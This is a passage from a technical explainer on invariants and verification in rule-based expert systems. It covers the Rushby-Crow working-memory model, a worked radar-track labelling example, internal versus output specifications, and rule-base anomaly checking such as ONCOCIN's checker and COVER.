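# Invariants on the facts and rules inside knowledge-based systems

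## What are the facts, rules and invariants of a knowledge-based system?

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores knowledge as explicit facts and rules, separate from the general engine that applies them. A fact might be that radar track 7 is slow. A rule might add the label "ship" to any slow track that has no label yet. The engine contains nothing about radar, so with other facts and rules it could diagnose a faulty pump. The best-known knowledge-based systems are expert systems, which encode the working knowledge of specialists in a narrow field. Most of the theory on verifying them dates from the 1980s and 1990s.

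Because the facts are explicit, an engineer can write requirements about them directly, for example that no track is ever labelled both "ship" and "plane", even for one step. An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout every possible run. Defining "every possible run" exactly requires a model of the facts, the rules and the engine.

The rule format is older than artificial intelligence. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, trace it to Post, who proposed "production systems" in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation, and "production" means "rule" in the older literature. The two rule languages that matter most for what follows are OPS5 and CLIPS. OPS5 came out of Carnegie-Mellon University, where work on its family of languages began in 1975, and its reference is Forgy's *OPS5 User's Manual* (1981). NASA's contractors used CLIPS, the C Language Production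 System, to write the rule base that later became a test case for verification. CLIPS is still in circulation, and its project documents version 6.4.2 and lists a tutorial from 2022.

Forgy's manual illustrates the format with a small rule: if there is an active goal to find a block of a certain colour, and there is a block of that colour, then create a result that points to the block and mark the goal as satisfied. The colour is a variable that must have the same value in both conditions, so one rule works for blocks of any colour. Systems in OPS5 and CLIPS run by forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the current facts and fires a rule whose conditions they meet, and the changed facts can then enable further rules. Backward chaining starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it. In a forward-chaining system, the order of the steps depends on the facts and is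 not written down by a programmer, which makes it easy to add a rule but hard to foresee everything the rule will do.

Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, quotes the software engineer David Parnas as saying that rules obtained by studying people "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Developers then add a new rule for each case that the old ones miss, and Parnas complained that nobody can predict the behaviour of a program that has grown this way. An invariant is a weaker requirement than full predictability, so it may be achievable.

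### A model in four sets

The model used here comes from Rushby and Crow's *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990), a study for NASA. The model greatly simplifies CLIPS but keeps the part that matters for proofs.

Working memory, written W, is the set of facts that the system holds at a given moment. Each fact is a variable-free atomic formula: a predicate applied to particular things, such as slow(7). The rule base is a set of condition-action rules, and four sets of formulas describe rule number k:

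- Pₖ, the positive conditions, which must be present in working memory;
- Nₖ, the negated conditions, which must be absent from it;
- Aₖ, the facts that the rule asserts, that is, adds;
- Rₖ, the facts that it retracts, that is, removes.

These formulas may contain variables. A substitution θ puts a particular thing in place of each variable, so that with θ = {t ↦ 7} the formula slow(t) becomes slow(7). Rule k is applicable to W under θ when

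Pₖθ ⊆ W and W ∩ Nₖθ = ∅.

In words, working memory contains all of the positive conditions and none of the negated ones. "Not plane(7)" therefore means only that working memory has no record of track 7 as a plane, not that anyone has established that track 7 is something else. Rushby and Crow also require every variable in a negated condition to appear in a positive one, so that once the engine has matched the positive conditions, it only has to check that particular facts are absent.

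Firing the rule produces a new working memory:

(W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ.

When a rule fires, the engine removes the facts the rule retracts, adds the facts it asserts and leaves all other facts unchanged. The formula assumes that no rule retracts and asserts the same fact in one firing. It does not tie a fact to the reasons a rule asserted it, so the fact can remain after those reasons no longer hold. For example, if a rule labels a track a ship because it is slow, and the track then speeds up, the label stays until some other rule removes it.

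The engine repeats the recognise-act cycle, in which it finds the rules whose conditions hold, chooses one and carries out its actions. It stops when no rule applies or when a rule executes a halt action.

Rushby and Crow's model leaves out input and output, as well as rules that create new rules while the program runs, which some versions of OPS5 allowed. An invariant proved in the model therefore covers only a fixed rule base. The model also treats a firing as a single step, whereas in OPS5, according to Forgy, a rule's actions take effect one at a time, in the order they are written. A rule that asserts one label and then retracts another leaves both in working memory between the two actions. No other rule can react at that point, because the engine matches rules again only after the firing ends, but whoever writes the requirement must decide whether that point counts as a state.

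### Which rule fires first

Often several rules are applicable at once, or one rule is applicable under several substitutions. The engine's policy for choosing among them is conflict resolution. Rushby and Crow describe three components of it in CLIPS:

- *Refractoriness.* A rule that has just fired does not fire again until the conditions that enabled it have changed. Without this, an engine could fire one rule on the same facts for ever.
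- *Recency.* The engine prefers a rule that newly asserted facts have enabled to one that has been waiting for some time, which keeps a line of reasoning together.
- *Salience.* The programmer can attach an integer priority to a rule, and rules with higher numbers generally go first.

Rules of equal salience that become enabled simultaneously may fire in any order, as far as the language definition is concerned.

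In OPS5, each element of working memory carries a time tag, an integer that shows when the system created or last modified it. OPS5 has two strategies for choosing which rule to fire. LEX discards matches that have already fired, then compares the time tags of the remaining matches, starting with the newest element in each. If there is a tie, it prefers the rule whose conditions involve more tests, then picks arbitrarily if the tie remains. MEA first compares the time tags of the elements that matched each rule's first condition, so that new data are less likely to pull the system away from its current task. The *CLIPS User's Guide* lists seven strategies, one of which is random.

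The same rules on the same facts can produce different runs under different policies. Rushby and Crow conclude that rule languages are not declarative, as their proponents often claimed, because one cannot tell from the rules alone what the program will do. Their model represents the policy as a function select(W), which returns either a rule and a substitution or the instruction to halt. This is too simple, because refractoriness and recency depend on what happened earlier. An accurate version would be select(W, h), where h is a record of all firings so far. They judged it very difficult to write this function down for CLIPS, so they concentrated on properties that hold whatever select returns. This uses the idea of "approximate semantics", which Rushby and Whitehurst introduced in *Formal verification of AI software* (1989).

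### States and the properties of runs

In this model, a state is the content of working memory between two firings. A reachable state is one that some run can produce. The initial working memory W₀ is reachable, and if W is reachable and the engine may fire rule k on it under θ, then (W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ is reachable too. The number of reachable states depends on the policy, since a strict policy excludes some firings. The set of reachable states is largest when every applicable rule may fire, and a condition that is true in every state of that set remains true under any policy.

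An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. A transition property is a condition on the states before and after each step, for example that no step turns a track labelled only "plane" into one labelled only "ship". A transition property can catch errors that an invariant misses, because each of those states may be acceptable on its own.

Both belong to a wider class, the safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event. If a run breaks it, the breach happens at a definite step, and nothing later in the run can undo the breach. A liveness property requires that some good event happen eventually, and no finite stretch of a run can break it, because the event may still happen later. Rushby and Crow classify the requirement that a fault-detection system not detect spurious faults as a safety property, and the requirement that faults of a certain class not go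 undetected as a liveness property. Adding a deadline to the second requirement makes it a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite event. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "No track has two labels" is a safety property even if a second label could not harm anybody.

The distinction comes from the study of concurrent programs, and the proof methods for rules come partly from there too. In *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*, Gamble, Roman and colleagues (1991) adopted a proof logic from concurrent programming and wrote their specifications as assertions about the program's state.

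### Track 7

The following three rules are an illustration and come from no fielded system. They label radar tracks by speed.

- R1: slow(t), not plane(t), not ship(t) ⇒ assert ship(t)
- R2: fast(t), not plane(t) ⇒ assert plane(t)
- R3: ship(t), plane(t) ⇒ retract ship(t)

(R1 to R3 are rule names here, unrelated to the retraction sets Rₖ above.) Working memory must never contain both ship(t) and plane(t) for the same track t. R3 looks like the kind of rule that Parnas had in mind, one that somebody wrote after seeing a track with two labels, to clean it up.

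The model has no input, so it needs a place for the sensor. The simplest way to add the sensor is to treat a new reading as another kind of step, which replaces slow(t) with fast(t) in one go. In *Requirements Specification and Analysis of Command and Control Systems*, van de Pol, Hooman and de Jong handle input in much the same way. Their specifications describe state variables constrained by an invariant and map each input event to a state transition.

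Suppose that track 7 is slow at first and then speeds up.

| Step | What happens | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | {slow(7)} |
| 1 | R1 fires with t = 7 | {slow(7), ship(7)} |
| 2 | The sensor replaces slow(7) by fast(7) | {fast(7), ship(7)} |
| 3 | R2 fires with t = 7 | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)} |
| 4 | R3 fires with t = 7 | {fast(7), plane(7)} |

After step 1 no rule is applicable, because R1 has blocked itself by asserting ship(7), and the engine waits. Step 2 removes the reason for the label ship(7) but leaves it in working memory. R2 is now applicable, since its only negated condition is the absence of plane(7). R2 retracts nothing, so the formula for firing gives the old working memory plus plane(7). This state contains both labels, which breaks the requirement. R3 then retracts ship(7), after which no rule is applicable, and the run ends with only the label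 plane(7), which fits the track's speed.

The requirement is therefore not an invariant of this system. The violation at step 3 is transient, meaning that later steps remove it before the system halts or reports, but it still counts as a violation despite R3.

Conflict resolution does not cause the breach. At most one rule is applicable at any point in this run, so every policy produces the same sequence. Giving R3 the highest salience would not prevent the breach, because R3 becomes applicable only when both labels are already present. The policy can affect how long the breach lasts. If a slow track 8 appears just after step 3, R1 is applicable to track 8 while R3 is applicable to track 7. An engine that goes by recency will fire R1 on track 8 first, leaving track 7 with both labels for another step. A high salience for R3 would then shorten the breach.

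A single track has one of two speeds and any combination of the two labels, which gives eight conceivable states. If the track starts out slow and unlabelled, and the sensor can only change slow to fast, six of the eight are reachable, including one with both labels. The two unreachable states are the slow track labelled only "plane" and the slow track with both labels, so "no slow track is labelled a plane" is an invariant. If the sensor can also change fast to slow, all eight states become reachable and the invariant no longer holds. An invariant therefore depends on the rules, the starting facts and whatever the outside world may do to working memory. Listing states quickly becomes impractical as tracks are added. Ten tracks have 8¹⁰ combinations, just over a billion, which is a good reason to prove invariants rule by rule instead.

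A liveness property for the same system is that every track eventually gets a label. Whether it holds depends on the policy. If new tracks keep arriving as fast as the engine can label them, an engine that always handles the newest facts first may never get back to an old one. That track then stays unlabelled forever, although no single step is wrong.

Whether track 7 ever has two labels also depends on timing. If the sensor reports the higher speed before R1 fires, working memory goes from {slow(7)} to {fast(7)} and then, by R2, to {fast(7), plane(7)}, so track 7 never has two labels. This run ends with the same facts as the run in the table, so the two can't be distinguished from the final working memory alone.

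## How does a specification of internal states differ from one of outputs?

A customer who sees only the final label of track 7 cannot tell which of the two runs produced it, and may not care. Whether the difference between the runs matters depends on the kind of specification. An external-behaviour specification restricts how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, while an internal-state specification restricts what working memory or the rule base may contain.

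Write i for the inputs of a run and o for its outputs. An external-behaviour specification is then a set B of acceptable pairs, and the system meets it if

(i, o) ∈ B for every run.

An internal-state specification usually takes the form of a predicate P on working memory, and the system meets it if

P(W) for every reachable state W,

which makes P an invariant. B does not mention W, so it still makes sense if an engineer replaces the rule base with a lookup table. P makes sense only for a system that keeps the kind of facts that P is about.

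### Neither kind implies the other

Suppose the system with rules R1 to R3 reports its labels only when no rule is applicable, and B requires exactly one label for every track that has a speed. The system meets B under any conflict resolution strategy. If such a track had both labels, R3 would be applicable, and if it had neither, R1 or R2 would be, so in both cases the system would still be running. Track 7 has both labels for one step before the report, so the system violates the internal requirement even though it meets the external one.

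Conversely, a system can satisfy the internal invariant and still produce wrong outputs. Suppose somebody mistypes R1 so that it asserts plane(t) instead of ship(t). No rule now asserts "ship", so no track can acquire both labels and the invariant holds in every run, but the system reports every slow ship as a plane. An empty rule base would also satisfy the invariant.

In *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications* (1995), Meseguer and Preece compared checking a rule base for consistency with checking that a numerical program never overflows. The overflow check is useful, but a program that passes it can still compute the wrong number. They admit that the analogy is somewhat exaggerated, though it fits the mistyped R1 exactly.

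An internal invariant does imply an output property when the outputs depend on working memory in a known way. Suppose that the system computes each report from the state at that moment, so that the report is out(W). If P is an invariant, and if

P(W) ⇒ Q(out(W)) for every W,

then every report has property Q. For example, if out(W) is the list of all labels in W, then "no track ever has both labels" implies "no report shows a track with both labels".

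This inference can fail for ordinary reasons. The display might still show a label that the engine has retracted. Or the reporting program might read all the "ship" labels, pause while the engine replaces ship(7) with plane(7) in a single step, and then read all the "plane" labels. The states before and after the replacement both satisfy the invariant, but the report lists track 7 as both a ship and a plane because the program combined labels from the two states.

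Q is also a condition on outputs alone. To prove a claim about inputs and outputs together, such as "the system reports slow tracks as ships", an engineer needs an invariant that relates labels to readings, for instance that every track labeled "ship" is slow. That condition fails at step 2 of track 7's run, and it could hold only if the sensor's step also withdrew the old label. Even then, the invariant would imply something about ships at sea only if the recorded speed matched the real one.

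Conversely, an output property implies an internal one only if the outputs reveal the relevant part of working memory at every step, which few systems' outputs do.

### How badly may the system perform?

Outputs of knowledge-based systems are hard to specify because often nobody can say what the right output would be. Rushby pointed out in 1988 that almost any output may look reasonable when the system produces it, and that an error may come to light only at an autopsy or when mechanics strip down an engine. Human experts are an imperfect standard too. He cites an evaluation of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, in which a panel of experts graded its recommendations mixed in with those of nine people, from students to faculty members. The panel judged MYCIN correct in only 65% of cases, but none of the nine people scored better than 62.5%, so neither the system nor the people would have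 met a specification that required correct advice in every case.

Rushby responded by separating the requirements that engineers can state precisely from those that they perhaps can't. Service requirements cover things like input and output formats, processing rate and explanation facilities, and he expects them to be as rigorous as those for any other program. Competency requirements cover whatever depends on knowledge or on comparison with human skill. His example is diagnosing a machine's faults as competently as the factory's experts do.

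Rushby further divides competency requirements into desired and minimum competency. Desired competency describes how well the system should perform, probably relative to human experts. Minimum competency describes how badly it is allowed to perform, and Rushby thinks it may have much in common with a safety specification. He argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988) that for many systems, the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works.

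His main example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), which his institute, SRI, developed. AALPS plans how to load army divisions and their equipment, including tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. Sometimes the crew has to unload by parachute in flight, and the aircraft must stay stable as heavy equipment moves around inside and drops out. The desired competency is a near-optimal loading plan. This is hard to specify because defining an optimal plan is hard, and determining whether a given plan is optimal is even harder. The minimum competency is much more precise, requiring that the aircraft's trim stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading.

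To put this in symbols, let a plan lead to the loads L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ, where Lⱼ lists what is on board at stage j and where it stands. If item x has weight w(x) and position d(x) along the aircraft, the requirement might read

a ≤ Σ w(x)·d(x) / Σ w(x) ≤ b for every stage j,

where the sums run over everything in Lⱼ, with the aircraft itself counted as one of the items. The fraction is the centre of gravity, and a and b are its limits. Rushby notes that a separate program can test this by examining the plan that AALPS produces and computing the centre of gravity at each stage.

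The "at every stage" requirement is an invariant of the aircraft, but it constrains only the output of AALPS. While searching, the program could hold badly balanced layouts in working memory and still meet the requirement, as long as the final plan was sound. The corresponding requirement on internal states, "working memory never contains an unbalanced layout", is stricter. It could even prevent the program from finding a good plan, since the search may pass through unbalanced layouts.

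Why, then, object to a double label that lasts one step, if an unbalanced layout is harmless? The difference lies in how the rest of the system uses the fact. A layout under consideration is a proposal, whereas ship(7) is a statement that other rules may treat as true. An internal requirement for a load planner could respect this by applying only to layouts that the system has marked as approved:

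approved(p) ∈ W ⇒ plan p keeps the aircraft in trim.

Preece's *Building the Right System Right*, published ten years after Rushby's report, applies the same division between minimum and desired requirements to a vehicle-loading system. Minimum requirements will often state what the system must never do, such as produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the vehicle's operators. The desired requirement is that at least 90% of the configurations should be within 15% of optimal, though it may be very difficult to determine what "optimal" means. This desired requirement is external. The limit on unbalanced loads and the ban on double labels are both minimum requirements, but the first is external and the second is internal, so classifying a requirement as minimum doesn't by itself settle whether it should apply to outputs or to internal states.

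Engineers can sometimes check even desired competency without experts. If an accurate mathematical model of a machine exists, Rushby suggests injecting faults into the model, passing the resulting symptoms to the diagnostic system and comparing its answers with the faults. This is a good check, but it is still a check on outputs. For medical diagnosis, he thought there was almost certainly no alternative to evaluation against human experts, except possibly linear statistical models.

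### Black boxes, glass boxes and the Dutch method

Software engineers have older terms for the same distinction. As Meseguer and Preece describe them, a black-box specification, or "contract", gives only the correct relation between data and results, while a glass-box specification, or "blueprint", prescribes the internal workings that produce those results. When both exist, engineers can verify the glass-box specification against the black-box one, and then the finished system against the glass-box one. Meseguer and Preece observe that the formal languages developed for knowledge-based systems tend to merge the two into a single description, so readers have to work out the input-output behaviour from the whole.

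An internal invariant is a glass-box requirement, but it only excludes some states along the way to a solution, whereas a blueprint describes how the system constructs that solution. An invariant is closer to the "mini-models" that Meseguer and Preece discuss as an alternative, in which engineers specify separate aspects of a system independently and verify the system against each. They recommend considering this approach for complex, ill-structured systems, where a complete specification may not be achievable.

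The Dutch method for command and control systems takes a middle position. Van de Pol and colleagues want to specify how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, but they consider a direct specification infeasible for most applications, so they introduce an internal state to help do this. In one of their examples, a sensor measurement arrives, the system updates a track's position, and the new position shows that the aircraft has left its air lane. This should trigger an interrogation to establish whether the aircraft is friend or foe. It is more natural to tie the interrogation to the change of state, "the track left its lane", than to the arrival of a measurement, since most measurements don't require an interrogation.

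They tried the method on track fusion, a subsystem of an existing command and control system. Several sensors may detect the same object and report slightly different sensor tracks, which the system should combine into one system track. The state contains the current sensor tracks, the current system tracks, information about each system track, and a relation "joined" between the two sorts of track. The invariant has three parts:

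- only tracks that are present in the state are joined;
- each sensor track is joined to exactly one system track;
- each system track has at least one sensor track joined to it.

Outputs depend on pairs of states. For example, the system warns the operator when a sensor track belongs to one system track before a step and a different one after it.

This use of an invariant differs from the one in the previous section. Van de Pol and colleagues build the invariant into the definition of a step, so a transition can happen only if the next state satisfies it. The invariant therefore cannot fail, but they must prove that the system never gets stuck, meaning that some permitted next state exists for every input the environment is allowed to send. A rule engine does not guarantee that the invariant holds, as R2 showed, so for a rule base the invariant itself must be proved.

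They also treat an input event and the transition it causes as instantaneous. A rule base may need several firings to process one sensor message, and their model omits the states in between. If the system with R1 to R3 always finishes its firings before the next reading arrives, track 7 has one label before the message about its higher speed and one label afterwards. The ban on double labels therefore holds if only the states between messages count. An internal-state specification is incomplete until it defines the size of a step. Here, a step is still a single firing.

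### What an internal requirement can express

The track requirement is one kind of condition. The table lists six, each with a formula that must hold for all values of its variables. W′ is the working memory after a step from W, and L(t, W) is the set of labels that track t has in W.

| Kind | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | not (ship(t) ∈ W and plane(t) ∈ W) | No track has both labels |
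| Uniqueness | joined(s, u) ∈ W and joined(s, v) ∈ W ⇒ u = v | A sensor track belongs to at most one system track |
| Reference to existing objects | joined(s, u) ∈ W ⇒ sensor(s) ∈ W and system(u) ∈ W | Only recorded tracks are joined |
| Numeric bound | dose(p, m, d) ∈ W ⇒ 0 ≤ d ≤ max(m) | No recorded dose d of drug m for patient p exceeds the drug's maximum |
| Transition property | not (L(t, W) = {plane} and L(t, W′) = {ship}) | No step turns a plane directly into a ship |
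| Condition on the rule base | ship(t) ∈ Aₖ ⇒ plane(t) ∉ Aₖ and plane(t) ∈ Nₖ ∪ Rₖ | A rule that adds "ship" does not add "plane", and either requires its absence or removes it |

The dose example adapts a requirement from Meseguer and Preece that a medical system must not prescribe a dose that puts the patient's life at risk. Their version constrains the output. The version in the table is stronger because it covers every dose the system records while it works. As with the load planner, whether the stronger version is sensible depends on whether a recorded dose is a decision or only a candidate.

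Uniqueness allows a sensor track to have no system track, but the second constraint in the Dutch case study requires exactly one, which adds an existence condition. Existence conditions are awkward for rule bases. "Every track has a label" becomes false when a new track arrives and stays false until a rule labels it, so it is not an invariant of any system that records tracks first and labels them later. The Dutch specification avoids this problem by recording a new sensor track and joining it to a system track in the same step. The designer of a rule-based system would have to do the same or weaken the condition, for example to "every track has a label when no rule is applicable".

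An engineer can convert a transition property into an invariant by storing the relevant part of the previous state in the current one. If the system keeps a copy of each track's previous labels, the ban on turning planes into ships becomes a condition on a single state. No track may have "only plane" in the copy and "only ship" in its current labels. The system must store these extra facts and update the copy at every step.

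The condition on the rule base constrains the rules themselves, so one can check it without running the system. It also applies with the labels exchanged, so any rule that adds "plane" must exclude or remove "ship". R1 passes because "not plane(t)" is among its conditions. R2, the rule behind the double label, fails because it neither requires the absence of "ship" nor retracts it. If each rule labels only one track at a time and only the rules change labels, the two conditions together guarantee mutual exclusion from any acceptable starting state. Other conditions on the rule base are more general. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes four types of rule-base anomaly, none specific to radar or medicine: redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency.

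### The world and the records

"Nothing is both a ship and a plane" and "the system never records anything as both" sound alike, but they are different claims:

- about the world: for every object t, not (ship(t) and plane(t));
- about the records: for every t, not (ship(t) ∈ W and plane(t) ∈ W).

Database researchers encountered this distinction earlier when studying integrity constraints, which are conditions that stored data must satisfy. *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* (Motik, Horrocks and Sattler, 2009) summarises the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's argument, from the late 1980s, that these constraints describe the allowed states of the database rather than the world. They are therefore "epistemic", meaning that they concern what the database knows.

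This difference matters for constraints about missing data. Suppose that every person must have a social security number, and that the only fact on record is that Peter is a person. Evaluating the constraint on the records themselves gives the intended result: Peter's entry violates it, and an empty database satisfies it. Two tests that treat the constraint as a statement about the world each get one of these cases wrong. Testing whether the constraint is consistent with the records misses Peter's missing number, because he may have one that nobody entered. Testing whether the records logically imply the constraint rejects the empty database, which implies nothing about who has a number, although nothing is missing from it. The formulas in the table contain "∈ W" because they all evaluate conditions on the records.

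OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard language for describing the concepts of a field and how they relate. Motik and colleagues report that its users often write axioms that they intend as checks. A relational database that requires every person to have a social security number rejects an entry without one. An OWL system with the corresponding axiom accepts the entry and infers that the person has some unknown number. The gap is smaller for mutual exclusion, because a consistency test misses absent facts but detects contradictions, such as a track with both labels when an axiom states that nothing is both.

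Motik and colleagues only partly accept Reiter's view. They argue that a constraint in a relational database has two roles, because it describes both the possible worlds and the allowed states of the data. They propose that whoever writes an OWL knowledge base mark some axioms as integrity constraints, which the system then uses as checks, and leave the others for inference. Database researchers were still working on the question in 2020, when *Epistemic Integrity Constraints for Ontology-Based Data Management* used the epistemic approach for data spread over several sources.

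The claim about the world supports the requirement on the records. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (1996) notes that, on Reiter's approach, statements that are guaranteed to be true implicitly support the constraints. In the case of tracks, if nothing is both a ship and a plane, and everything in working memory is true, then working memory cannot contain both ship(7) and plane(7). So if both do appear, and the claim about the world is right, at least one record is false. The requirement is useful because a program can detect this kind of falsehood from the records alone. It can't detect a single wrong label, which breaks no rule about the records.

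The claim about the world may also be wrong. A flying boat is arguably both a ship and a plane, but a system with the invariant would have to omit one of two true labels. That may still be the right design if the operators need exactly one label to act, but the justification would then be the operators' needs.

### Labels with probabilities

Many classifiers give each label a probability rather than choosing one. Working memory might then record a probability of 0.6 that track 7 is a ship and 0.4 that it is a plane. "Never both" is the wrong requirement for such records, since both entries belong there. The claim that nothing is both a ship and a plane turns into a numeric bound:

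p(ship, t) + p(plane, t) ≤ 1 for every track t.

This is an ordinary invariant, and any working memory either satisfies it or does not. The uncertainty is only in the content of the records. The invariant is also just as easy to break for one step. Suppose track 7 has 0.9 for "ship" and 0.1 for "plane", and a new reading reverses the two. If one rule raises "plane" to 0.9 before another lowers "ship", the values sum to 1.8 until the second rule runs.

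Some part of the system usually needs a definite label. Suppose a label qualifies when its probability exceeds a threshold c. If c is at least ½ and the bound holds, two labels can never qualify together, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. If c is 0.4, two labels with probabilities 0.5 and 0.45 both qualify. This argument covers only which labels qualify at a given moment. If an old label stays in working memory after its probability has dropped, track 7 can again have two labels.

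A threshold can also make labels unstable, which mutual exclusion does not prevent. Rushby warned that the treatment of uncertainty in some expert systems may make their behaviour highly sensitive to small variations in the input. A track whose probability hovers around ½ could change from ship to plane and back with every reading, and each state would satisfy the invariant. A transition property can forbid such changes, or the designer can set a higher threshold for giving a label than for withdrawing it. Van de Pol and colleagues describe a similar approach in track fusion, where the criteria for separating a sensor track from its system track are usually not the exact negation of those for joining them, because the system would otherwise be unstable.

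A requirement that double labels be rare, say less than one in a million hours, is a reliability requirement on the system's behaviour over time rather than an invariant. A single double label shows that an invariant does not hold, but the system could still meet the required rate.

### Do internal requirements dictate the implementation?

Meseguer and Preece acknowledge a traditional objection that glass-box specifications blur the distinction between specification and design. The term "user requirements" conventionally refers to input-output behaviour alone, which implies that users do not care how the system achieves it. Rushby (1988) likewise defines a failure as a departure of the program's external behaviour from the user's requirements, and a fault as a defect that causes a failure under certain conditions. A double label that disappears before the report causes no failure in this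 sense. R1 to R3 would thus violate an internal requirement even where no user could find anything wrong with the reports.

The requirement also depends on the designer's vocabulary. Another designer might store only speeds and compute a label whenever the display needs one. Working memory would then contain neither ship(t) nor plane(t), so the ban on having both would hold whatever mistakes the system made.

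Meseguer and Preece note that glass-box specifications are already a major feature of formal methods for knowledge-based systems, and they decline to debate whether such specifications are appropriate. The extra detail in these specifications lets engineers verify specific parts of a system and obtain direct evidence that those parts are correct. In 1995 this benefit was largely a prediction, since they knew of no practical experience with formal specifications in the verification and validation of knowledge-based systems.

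The Dutch method contains the materials for a better answer, because the state there belongs to the specification and need not match the program's data structures. Van de Pol and colleagues advise modelling the information in a way that is independent of the implementation, and they allow several possible next states so that later designers keep some freedom. The missing piece is a translation, a function abs that takes the program's actual memory M to the facts in the specification. The requirement then becomes

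P(abs(M)) for every reachable memory M.

If a designer stores only speeds, abs performs the same computation as the display. The requirement then constrains that computation, which must never give one track two labels. The freedom to choose what to store requires a translation, which takes work to write and can contain errors.

An invariant also leaves open how the system satisfies it. The ban on double labels does not determine whether R2 should retract "ship" as it asserts "plane" or wait until another rule has retracted it, or whether each track should have a single field that can hold only one label. Van de Pol and colleagues count this as an advantage of invariants, since the specification need not describe how each transition maintains the condition. They also mention defining the type of states to include only those that satisfy the invariant, which is a more general form of the single-field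 solution.

The objection also depends on engineers knowing all the safety requirements before they know the design. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes a process in which they often do not. In its example, engineers add a fire suppression system to deal with fires in an aircraft's electronics bay, and must then consider what happens if that system fails. As engineers work out how a system operates, they may find potential hazards, which can lead to new safety requirements. The process repeats until it stabilises.

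In the track system, a double label is a possible hazard if another rule or program acts on the labels before the system reports them, and a ban on double labels is then a safety requirement. If nothing reads the labels before the report, the objection is correct and a requirement on the output is enough.

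## What faults can be found by reading the rules alone?

An engineer can see from reading R2, without running the track system, that it may create a double label. Programs can check rule bases for such faults in the same way. They need no test cases and can run before the rule base is finished.

### The 1982 checker

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes what is probably the first such program. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised physicians on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments. Each rule sets one parameter, such as the dose of a drug, in a stated context, such as one drug in a particular combination.

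The program groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it collects the parameters that appear in the rules' conditions, lists every combination of their values in a table, and enters the rules that apply to each combination. Two rules that apply to the same combination conflict if they give different results, and one is redundant if they give the same result. If no rule applies to a combination, a rule may be missing.

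One group in the article has seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan. They depend on three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. There are eight possible combinations of answers. The program found one conflict, one redundant pair and two gaps. In the conflict, two rules applied when blood counts were too low for a full dose, but only one reduced the dose for that reason. Both gaps concerned patients with low blood counts who were not in their first cycle after radiation.

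The checker would have raised false alarms for a quarter of the table if it had used only the rules' conditions and results. For patients with good blood counts in the first cycle after radiation, two rules apply and give different doses, whether or not it is also their first cycle of chemotherapy. But ONCOCIN marks one of the two rules as a default, which the system tries only if the ordinary rules fail, and the checker took these marks into account.

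Suwa and colleagues ran the program regularly while building ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because somebody had given a rule the wrong context. The article shows that the method finds real faults, but it gives no totals, so we can't tell what share of them the method finds.

Not every gap in a table needs a rule. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article, mentions pregnant men and alcoholic infants as combinations that no rule has to cover. When the developers discussed one meaningless combination, though, they realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really values of a single parameter. Combining parameters this way in the track system would replace the separate facts ship(t) and plane(t) with one label.

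### Four kinds of anomaly

Ten years later, Preece and colleagues used logic to define four types of rule-base anomaly. They call a set of input facts an environment, which is permissible unless it contains a combination of facts that experts have declared impossible. In the table, a "final conclusion" is one the system is meant to report, which here is a label.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
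|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule makes no difference to the final conclusions from any permissible environment | slow(t) ⇒ ship(t); slow(t), large(t) ⇒ ship(t) |
| Ambivalence | Some permissible environment leads to a forbidden combination | slow(t) ⇒ ship(t); high(t) ⇒ plane(t) |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its starting point | ship(t) ⇒ vessel(t); vessel(t) ⇒ ship(t) |
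| Deficiency | Some permissible environment leads to no final conclusion | slow(t) ⇒ ship(t); fast(t) ⇒ plane(t), when a speed can also be medium |

The second rule in the redundancy example is unnecessary because every large slow track is a slow track. The ambivalence example assumes that somebody has declared ship(t) and plane(t) incompatible, and the ambivalence disappears if they also declare that nothing is both slow and high. In the deficiency example, a track at medium speed never gets a label.

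These are symptoms, and the underlying fault may be of a different kind. For example, the rule about large slow tracks looks superfluous and may be a harmless leftover. But its author may have meant to write "slow and large" in the first rule too, in which case the rule that looks superfluous is the correct one.

### From a forbidden pair back to the inputs

Comparing rules two at a time misses problems that only appear when one rule feeds another. Suppose that the track system uses these rules, where transponder(t) means that an aircraft transponder has answered:

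- T1: slow(t), low(t) ⇒ surface(t)
- T2: surface(t) ⇒ ship(t)
- T3: transponder(t) ⇒ aircraft(t)
- T4: high(t) ⇒ aircraft(t)
- T5: aircraft(t) ⇒ plane(t)

The engineer declares two forbidden combinations, {ship(t), plane(t)} and {high(t), low(t)}. A table for the labels can show that T2 and T5 clash when a track is recorded as both "surface" and "aircraft", but not whether any inputs lead to a track being recorded that way. COVER, a tool that Preece's group developed in Montreal, checks for such inputs by chaining backwards from the conclusions. In outline, the search goes as follows.

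1. Take ship(t) and find the rules that conclude it. Only T2 does, so replace ship(t) with T2's condition, surface(t).
2. Repeat until only inputs are left. T1 turns surface(t) into {slow(t), low(t)}, which is the only environment for "ship".
3. Do the same for plane(t), following every alternative. T5 leads to aircraft(t), and from there T3 gives {transponder(t)} and T4 gives {high(t)}.
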